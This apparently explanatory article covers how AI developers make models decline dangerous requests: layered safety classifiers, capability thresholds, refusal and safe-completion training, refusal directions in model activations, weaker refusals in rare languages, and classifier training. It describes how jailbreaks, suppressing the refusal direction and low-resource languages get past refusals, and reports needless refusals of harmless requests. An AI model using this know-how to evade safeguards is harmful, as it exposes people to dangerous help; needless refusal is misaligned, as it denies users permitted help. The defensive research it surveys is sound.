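# Refusals, safety classifiers and rerouting: how AI models decline dangerous requests

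## What guardrails on AI models are

Guardrails on an AI model are measures that keep it from giving people dangerous help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon or a working tool for breaking into someone else's computers. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to decline certain requests. Others are separate software that monitors each conversation and can block an answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Since 2025, the companies with the strongest models have increasingly relied on both.

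A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model predicts each one from the tokens before it. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. The model usually reads other text too, including the company's own instructions, earlier parts of the conversation, and any files or web pages that the task involves. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as a spam filter. A safety classifier scores a conversation for danger and acts when the score passes a set level, called the threshold.

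### One request, from login to later review

Suppose a user pastes several thousand lines of code into a chat and asks for help finding security flaws. The user may have written the code and want to fix it before release, or may have stolen it from a company and want to break into that company's systems. The request and a good answer to it would be the same in both cases. Such requests are called dual-use because the help can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this example to explain why it does not block everything related to hacking.

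Before a request arrives, the company already knows something about the account, and it uses this mostly to decide how strict the later layers will be. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Users had to log in to reach its full hacking abilities, and those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. An individual researcher can join the lowest with a government ID, while Anthropic reviews every application for the highest together with the US government. Such schemes are generally called trusted access. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it rates as higher risk. Its model Astra refuses a broader range of requests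 from them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A safety classifier then examines the request. It covers everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger it even if the user typed nothing unusual. How it treats the request for flaws depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, anyone may use Claude Opus 5 to scan source code for flaws, but requests to generate an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) or to search compiled software for flaws can trigger the classifier. On the more capable Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tries to stop users from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and as a precaution it also blocks a large fraction of searches for easier ones.

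When a request trips the classifier, a less capable model often answers instead, and a notice tells the user about the switch. This fallback model has its own guardrails and may block the request too. The system blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning. A milder option, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls response steering, is to add instructions to the prompt that push the model towards a safer answer.

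If the request gets through, the model itself decides how to respond. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk security work and to refuse help with destructive actions against other people's systems. A model can also give a partial answer, helping as much as it can while leaving out the risky detail. For the pasted code, that might mean pointing to the faulty function and writing the repair, but not demonstrating an attack.

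Another check covers the answer while the model is writing it, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex first uses a fast classifier to check whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model matches it to a category in OpenAI's list of risky behaviours and determines whether the user may see it. The answer then continues or stops. On Claude, an answer can be blocked partway through, and the user still pays for the tokens already written.

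The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that someone has spread over many requests. One of its methods is to summarise individual interactions automatically and then analyse the summaries for each account. OpenAI records strikes against accounts and sends some high-risk cases to human reviewers. It can warn users, remove their access to advanced hacking abilities, or suspend or ban them. A user who asks fifty questions about code from fifty unrelated companies might attract attention, even though any one of those questions probably wouldn't.

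Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this layering as "defense in depth", in which no single mechanism is perfect but the combination makes misuse very difficult. How difficult depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each independently miss one dangerous request in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests because the same trick works on each, one in ten still gets through.

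### Errors, jailbreaks and uplift

One of the two errors a classifier can make is a false positive, where it blocks a harmless request. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives an example from April 2026. Helton asked Claude's coding tool to pick out interesting patterns in some new settings of git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, and received an error message about prohibited cyber content.

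A false negative is a dangerous request or answer that the classifier lets through. OpenAI hired people to look for false negatives in the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor. This is called red-teaming, an authorised attempt to defeat a system's guardrails to find weaknesses. In 2,151 hours, the testers found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because a lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous requests and accept more false alarms. On a deliberately hard set of user prompts, its monitor caught 77.8% of those that experts had labelled as risky, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. Neither figure applies directly to everyday use, where most prompts are easier to classify but dangerous ones are much rarer.

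A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's guardrails. In June 2026, for example, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its guardrails. That jailbreak was narrow, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a field. Companies worry far more about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack usually takes many steps, and an attacker needs help with most of them.

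How much a guardrail matters depends on uplift, the ability that a model gives a person beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have helped an attacker greatly, but a model that finds it today adds almost nothing because every security scanner detects it. The output is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge uplift from the text of an answer alone.

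### Why companies added layers around the model

Trained refusal was the first guardrail. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests when it released the chatbot in November 2022, and users were sharing jailbreaks within days. The damage was limited for some time, mainly because the models were of little use to a serious attacker. A jailbroken chatbot in 2023 mostly produced offensive text or facts that could also be found with a search engine.

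Refusal training has improved a great deal since then, but it still fails too often to be the only safeguard. On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. Astra therefore still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

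Separate layers have practical advantages too. A monitoring system can check everything an account has done, while the model answering a request normally has access to only one conversation. Classifiers are also easier to update. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic can generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them without retraining the main model.

Meanwhile, the models were becoming more useful to attackers. OpenAI tests hacking ability partly in simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.2-Codex completed about 53% of the scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex 80%. In biology, Anthropic asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions help in designing gene therapies and could also help in designing a dangerous virus. Anthropic's strongest models, which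 it had never trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models.

### Capability thresholds, and how the guardrails grew

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more than trained refusal. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company describes in advance, with a commitment to apply stronger guardrails to any model that reaches it. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI sets its own in its Preparedness Framework. The company tests each new model and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, or if the company cannot rule that out, the stronger guardrails must be in place before release.

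For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI cannot test this directly, so it uses three sets of tests as warning signs: hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and the simulated networks. A model that passes all three may still fall short of High, but OpenAI can no longer be confident that it does.

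The first of these steps came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. All its earlier models had used the level below, where the main protection against misuse was training the model to refuse. ASL-3 added classifiers that check both prompts and answers. Anthropic aimed only to prevent extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not to hide single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

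OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk, which OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) noted that OpenAI also held back full access for outside software, which would have let people automate the model at scale.

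Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex met its definition of High. In all three cases, the company acted because it could not rule out the possibility. That is cautious, but the companies also write the capability thresholds, run most of the tests and make the final judgement themselves.

The danger became real with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) let a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and repair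 flaws in important software. A general release of models this capable would have to wait for better guardrails.

After a nine-week wait, Anthropic released one new model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some guardrails removed, was for a small group of approved organisations. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both because of a US government order. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. A company could call an early chatbot safe because it was not capable of much harm, but Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so the case for releasing it depended on its guardrails.

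Strong guardrails soon became routine. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model and treated it as High in both biology and cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, for hacking. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This time OpenAI said it believed the model had actually reached the level, and it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the guardrails.

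## How models learn to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it no particular tendency to refuse, so a model with only this training will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as one for a cake recipe. The model learns to refuse in later training, which uses far less material and also teaches it to follow instructions.

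### Example answers, then rewards

The later training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs many prompts with ideal answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. For a harmful prompt, the ideal answer is a refusal. A request for help forging a prescription, for example, might be paired with a one-line apology. After enough examples, the model also refuses similar requests that were not in the training set.

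The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The grader is usually another language model, called a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model makes many of these comparisons using a written list of principles.

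A high refusal rate is poor evidence that the training worked, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, therefore gave several small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap, which is zero for a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing. In one published training recipe, the harm gap was already 0.55 after training on example answers. Two more stages, in which the model learned from comparisons and rewards, raised it to 0.80.

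Training methods also differ a great deal, as do the refusal rates of the resulting models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size from Mistral AI, refused 38% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

### Teaching the model the policy itself

In all of these methods, the developer's written policy affects only the examples and the scores. The model never reads the policy, so it has to work out the rules from individual cases. If the examples include refusals to explain how to poison a person and full answers about gardening, they don't settle whether the model should answer a farmer's question about poisoning rats. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some harmful answers and some refusals of harmless requests to this indirect learning, and also to the fact that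 earlier models had to answer at once, however difficult the case.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not have to answer at once. They were reasoning models, which write out a long series of working notes, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Deliberative alignment trained them to use those notes to think about the policy. It had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety material.
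2. It gave the model safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy. The model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that could also read the policy filtered out the poor examples.
3. OpenAI deleted the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The model had to produce the same reasoning without the policy in front of it, so it learned both the content of the rules and how to apply them.
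4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored new answers against the policy.

Nobody had to write or label any answers, so a company that changes its policy can easily repeat the method to generate new examples from the revised text.

OpenAI published a sample of o1's reasoning about a disguised request for help hiding payments from the police. In its chain of thought, o1 identified the real request, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and decided to refuse. OpenAI also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public test sets, one of jailbreaks and one of harmless questions that look dangerous. The o1 models achieved a better combination of resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions than the other models did.

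### Judging the answer instead of the user

Deliberative alignment still taught models to choose between complying and refusing, and the choice depended heavily on what the user seemed to want. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) show how easily this goes wrong. They gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical information about a dangerous subject. When the request was worded like an engineering exercise, o3 answered it in full, with figures and a list of parts, but it refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version in one sentence.

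In a milder example, one user writes, "List the tools and steps for opening a standard door lock without its key." Another writes, "Tell me how to get through a locked front door. List the tools and steps." A burglar could use the answer to either. If the model decides by apparent intent, a burglar can get an answer just by choosing the first wording, while an honest person who has lost a key but words the request clumsily may get no answer.

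Intent is hardest to judge in biology and cybersecurity, where dual-use requests are especially common. A policy that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden must either forbid whole topics, such as virology, or allow questions whose full answers would be dangerous. Yuan and colleagues propose judging the answer rather than the request. Their method, safe-completion training, teaches the model to help as much as it can without producing anything the policy forbids. OpenAI first used it in GPT-5, released in August 2025.

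The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what the model learns in each. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learns to choose among three kinds of answer instead of two. When the request is harmless, such as a question about how a lock works, it answers directly. When the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives a safe completion, which is general guidance without usable instructions. When it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses with redirection, giving a brief reason and suggesting something else. In one training example, a user asks whether it is possible to pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The ideal answer declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

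In the reinforcement learning stage, a grader gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and something in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for either of two reasons. An answer may do what the user asked, or it may serve the user's underlying interests, for instance by explaining a refusal well and offering a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores:

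r = h × s

Here is how the formula might rank four answers to the first lock question. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests calling a locksmith | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General account of why some locks are easy to pick | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

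Because the formula multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. If the formula added the scores instead, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answer would get the same total as a perfectly safe but useless one.

The table also shows that the bare refusal scores only slightly higher than the dangerous instructions. The formula gives the model little reason to prefer one to the other, but strong reason to avoid both, because a better option is nearly always available. These scores depend heavily on the grader. If it missed part of the danger in the full instructions and gave them 0.7 for safety, their overall score would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and training would favour them over the general account.

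OpenAI had to rewrite part of its policy so that the grader could apply it to answers. The old rules on wrongdoing depended on whether a prompt was a request for advice or instructions. The new ones depend on whether an answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures, help with troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas for wrongdoing can all count. Under the new rules, a question about car thieves' most effective methods gets a broad overview of well-known techniques. The new test is harder for a grader to apply than the old one, because how much an answer lowers the barrier depends partly on what the user could have found elsewhere.

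The model must still decline if a user states a wish to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. But sounding innocent is no longer enough to get a detailed answer. This also limits the help that honest users get. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the prompt worded like an engineering exercise, it withheld the figures, referred the user to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. A qualified technician with a legitimate job would have got more help from o3.

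### Whether safe completions work

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ordinary ChatGPT use. About two-thirds concerned illegal activity, and the rest involved hateful content, sexual content, or private or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automatic grader checked each answer against the policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

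The researchers compared two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair of experimental models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same design, data and amount of safety training. One had learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions, so any difference between them should come from the method. The second pair were released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3, so its results cannot be attributed entirely to safe-completion training.

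In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably minor. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose on all types of prompts, but by far the most on malicious ones, where the controlled model gained more than one point on the four-point scale. The model was mostly declining in a more informative way, which accounts for much of the gain. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives can score 3.

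GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were also less serious than o3's. The grader rated how harmful each unsafe answer was on 620 biology prompts, chosen because a full answer to many of them could help someone cause harm. It put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two worst categories, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail tends to leave some out even when it misjudges a request.

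All of these figures come from automatic graders run by the company that built the models, so it matters how they compare with human judgement. Yuan and colleagues recruited outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers, without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful of the pair |
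|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the graders about the direction of the change. They found GPT-5 much more helpful than o3 and modestly safer overall, though it gave half as many clearly unsafe answers. They still rated about one in ten of GPT-5's answers as unsafe or borderline unsafe, and the prompts came from ordinary users, not from experts trying to defeat the guardrails.

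Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to prefer more helpful answers that still comply with its policy, though without an explicit formula like OpenAI's.

### What later models changed

By September 2026, the share of safe completions had become OpenAI's main measure of how its models handle harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this share for the model with its surrounding classifiers switched off.

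GPT-5's graders scored the text of an answer. Newer models also work as agents, which run programs and use websites on a user's behalf, and an agent can do harm even when its final message is polite. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has therefore trained its models in simulated working environments, some built from real records of cybersecurity work, where the score depends on the model's actions as well as its words.

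OpenAI also trains models to withstand GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates attempts to get past their refusals. A model trained this way could easily learn to resist only GPT-Red, so half the prompts in each of OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests come from an attacker that was not used in the training. Astra refused far more often than its predecessors on these tests, but the comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had designed many of the prompts to defeat those earlier models.

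OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a second, more cautious refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that Astra normally gives. The account's history thus provides some of the information about intent that a single prompt lacks.

Astra must also infer the user's intent from the whole conversation. OpenAI tests it on long exchanges about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals that intent but the messages together do. The same reply could be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another, so judging the reply alone would not be enough.

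The biology results still show a trade-off between safety and needless refusals. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI scored Astra's safety at 0.998 on the most severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones, up from 0.943 and 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, twice Sol's rate. Sol had cut that rate from 8.3% in GPT-5.5, but scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both safety measures.

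OpenAI trains these biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. This should help, but the model and the classifiers still have to interpret the same difficult requests.

### A refusal direction inside the model

None of this training specifies how a model should carry out a refusal internally. Researchers have studied how models do this mainly in open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, in a series of steps called layers. If there were only two numbers, each token's activations would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow on it. The geometry works the same way with thousands of numbers.

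Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in models' activations that corresponds to refusing. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference gives a direction from typical harmless requests towards typical harmful ones.

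To test whether this direction causes refusal or only accompanies it, Arditi and colleagues added it to a model's activations during harmless requests, and the model began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, which is a serious weakness in any model that people can download and modify.

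The finding was striking because one simple feature seemed to control refusals across the many subjects covered in training, from weapons to defamation. It also suggested that refusal training adds something like a switch and leaves the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects unchanged.

Later work has complicated the picture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not average activations. They used an optimisation procedure to search directly for directions that control refusal, and found many. In some models these directions fill a cone with up to five dimensions. A cone in this sense is built from a few basic arrows, b₁ to bₙ, and contains every combination

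r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. Every direction inside the cone controls refusal, so the single arrow that Arditi and colleagues found was one of infinitely many that would have worked.

These directions could still be part of one mechanism, even if they are at right angles, because a later layer may mix them so that changing one also alters the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if intervening on either one left the other's effect on the model unchanged. Several refusal directions passed this test, which suggests that a model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

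Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when a question is too vague to answer or asks about the model's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

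Yet when Joad and colleagues strengthened these directions one at a time, the effect was almost the same every time. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a rule or asked for missing information. This partly reconciles the earlier results, because refusal has a varied internal structure with a shared core, and a crude intervention on almost any part of it also affects the core. Strengthening refusal, at least in this simple way, therefore does not make a model better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones.

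### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests that models refuse with harmless ones that they answer. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and the model's response, so the resulting direction could represent either the harmfulness of a request or the decision to refuse it. In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

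Researchers examined the models' activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, the activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to refuse. These models therefore seem to assess harm first and decide whether to refuse slightly later, and the decision does not always follow from the assessment.

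Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but when they strengthened the refusal direction, it mostly stayed at "No". The harmfulness direction had changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction had affected only its tendency to refuse.

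The second half of this result is open to question. When Zhao and colleagues presented *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, because a model that had decided to refuse would not have answered at all. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow, prompting the model to produce words that typically express refusal without any deeper decision to decline. If so, harm and refusal are still represented separately, but "I should refuse" overstates what the second direction represents.

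If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can classify a request correctly and still respond wrongly, which from the outside looks the same as misunderstanding the request. It can classify a request as harmful and comply anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that this happens with some jailbreaks, which weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. The remaining harmfulness signal is one reason to build classifiers that use a model's activations. A model can also classify a request as harmless and still refuse, perhaps because the wording resembles that of requests it was trained to refuse. More training examples of dangerous requests may not help much in either case, since the model has already classified the request correctly.

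As a remedy, *HARC* (2026) proposes fine-tuning that ties the two signals together. It penalises the model whenever a harmful prompt activates one direction without the other, so an attacker would have to suppress both. The penalty applies both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes its answer, because some attacks hide the harm so well that the harmfulness signal appears only after the model has started answering.

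*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the refusal signal to make small open models refuse constructively, as OpenAI trains its own models to do, but without retraining. The system measures how closely the activations at the end of a prompt align with the refusal direction. If the alignment is positive, it pushes the model first towards refusing and then, as the answer goes on, increasingly towards explanation and safe alternatives. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this produced more constructive refusals without spoiling the answers to harmless questions.

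Kwon and colleagues also compared their trigger with a detector that Zhao and colleagues had built from the harmfulness signal. On prompts from data sets that neither had used before, the harmfulness detector missed many harmful requests, and the refusal signal separated harmful from harmless requests more consistently. This seems to conflict with the idea that the harmfulness signal is more reliable than the refusal signal. One possible explanation is that harm takes different forms. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of risk than the refusal direction does, so a detector built from a few kinds of harm may not recognise the rest.

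### Uneven refusal across languages

The gap between recognising harm and refusing is especially wide in languages that are rare in the training data. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used Google Translate to translate 385 harmful prompts into 17 other languages and gave them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each harmful prompt, they also wrote a harmless one with the same sentence structure and length. They sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists. English, Spanish and Chinese are in the top tier, Arabic and Korean in the second, Hindi and Swahili in the third, and Yoruba and Zulu in the fourth.

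Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful prompts in the top tier, but more than 70% in the bottom two. In the lowest tier, its failure rate was nearly 80%, compared with about 55% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya Expanse, which Cohere designed for multilingual use. The ranking suggests that deliberate work on other languages helps, but unevenly, since Aya Expanse still failed on 95% of the Swahili prompts.

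These figures probably overstate the practical danger. Ifebi and colleagues discarded garbled replies and those in the wrong language, but they counted every other reply that was not a refusal as a failure. A small model that writes poor Zulu may give a vague or mistaken answer that is useless to anyone. The figures do show how much less often the models refuse.

The activations point to two causes. For languages in the third tier, Ifebi and colleagues could train a simple classifier on the activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. The activations encoded the difference but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, which means the models had largely lost the information about what made the request harmful.

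The two causes need different fixes. In Hindi, the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so refusal training might be enough to make it refuse the harmful ones. In Yoruba, the model would first have to understand the language better. This would also make its answers more useful, including any harmful answers it still gave, so refusal training in a language needs to keep pace with the model's fluency in it.

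## Classifiers that read the conversation

Developers train a safety classifier separately from the model it guards, so it needs its own training examples. Most classifiers learn from real examples, as a spam filter does from millions of unwanted messages. But very few people ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, and the next person to try may word the request quite differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes how Anthropic overcame this shortage by generating examples from written rules. Anthropic has built later classifiers in the same basic way.

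### From written rules to a trained classifier

The rules, called a classifier constitution, list in ordinary language the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. They are separate from the principles in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which shape the main model. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the blocked categories included acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed categories included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed list essential for limiting needless refusals. A classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might treat all chemistry as dangerous.

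A language model then writes the examples. An ordinary chat model would refuse to produce many of them, so Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which it had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. This model wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any examples that were refusals.

Next, Anthropic varied the examples without changing their meaning. It translated them, paraphrased them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. A harmful request keeps its label in every version, so the classifier has to learn what the versions have in common. Translation also addresses the weakness that Ifebi and colleagues found in trained refusals in rarer languages.

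Anthropic also used the helpful-only model as an automated attacker, giving it descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and having it generate new attacks, some of which ran over several messages. To balance the hostile material, Anthropic added a large pool of harmless requests and answers collected from contractors instead of its users.

The classifier starts as a language model, usually a small one. Anthropic fine-tunes it on the labelled examples until it gives high scores to harmful text and low scores to harmless text. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives. More kinds of variation generally helped too.

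The last step is to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues had one classifier for requests and another for answers, so they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives. For example, on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the system's refusal rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than that of the same model without classifiers.

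To block something new, the company can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic has since rewritten its biology constitution in this way.

### Trained classifiers and prompted ones

A simpler way to build a classifier is to give a general-purpose model the rules and a conversation and ask whether the conversation breaks them. A prompted classifier like this requires no new training data, and changes to the rules take effect at once. Anthropic tried this approach first. But the model has to process the instructions along with each conversation and must be fairly capable to apply them well. Fine-tuning also lets a developer correct a particular weakness by adding examples of it to the training data.

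Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One had only instructions, another reasoned step by step before deciding, and the third also had 32 worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, but they blocked more jailbreak attempts than any of the prompted versions, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run.

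OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI trained this reasoning model for classification in general, and each developer supplies the policy it should apply. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports that OpenAI recommends it when a danger is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train on, or when a well-explained decision matters more than a quick one. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate on complex or high-stakes risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run.

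### Stopping an answer partway through

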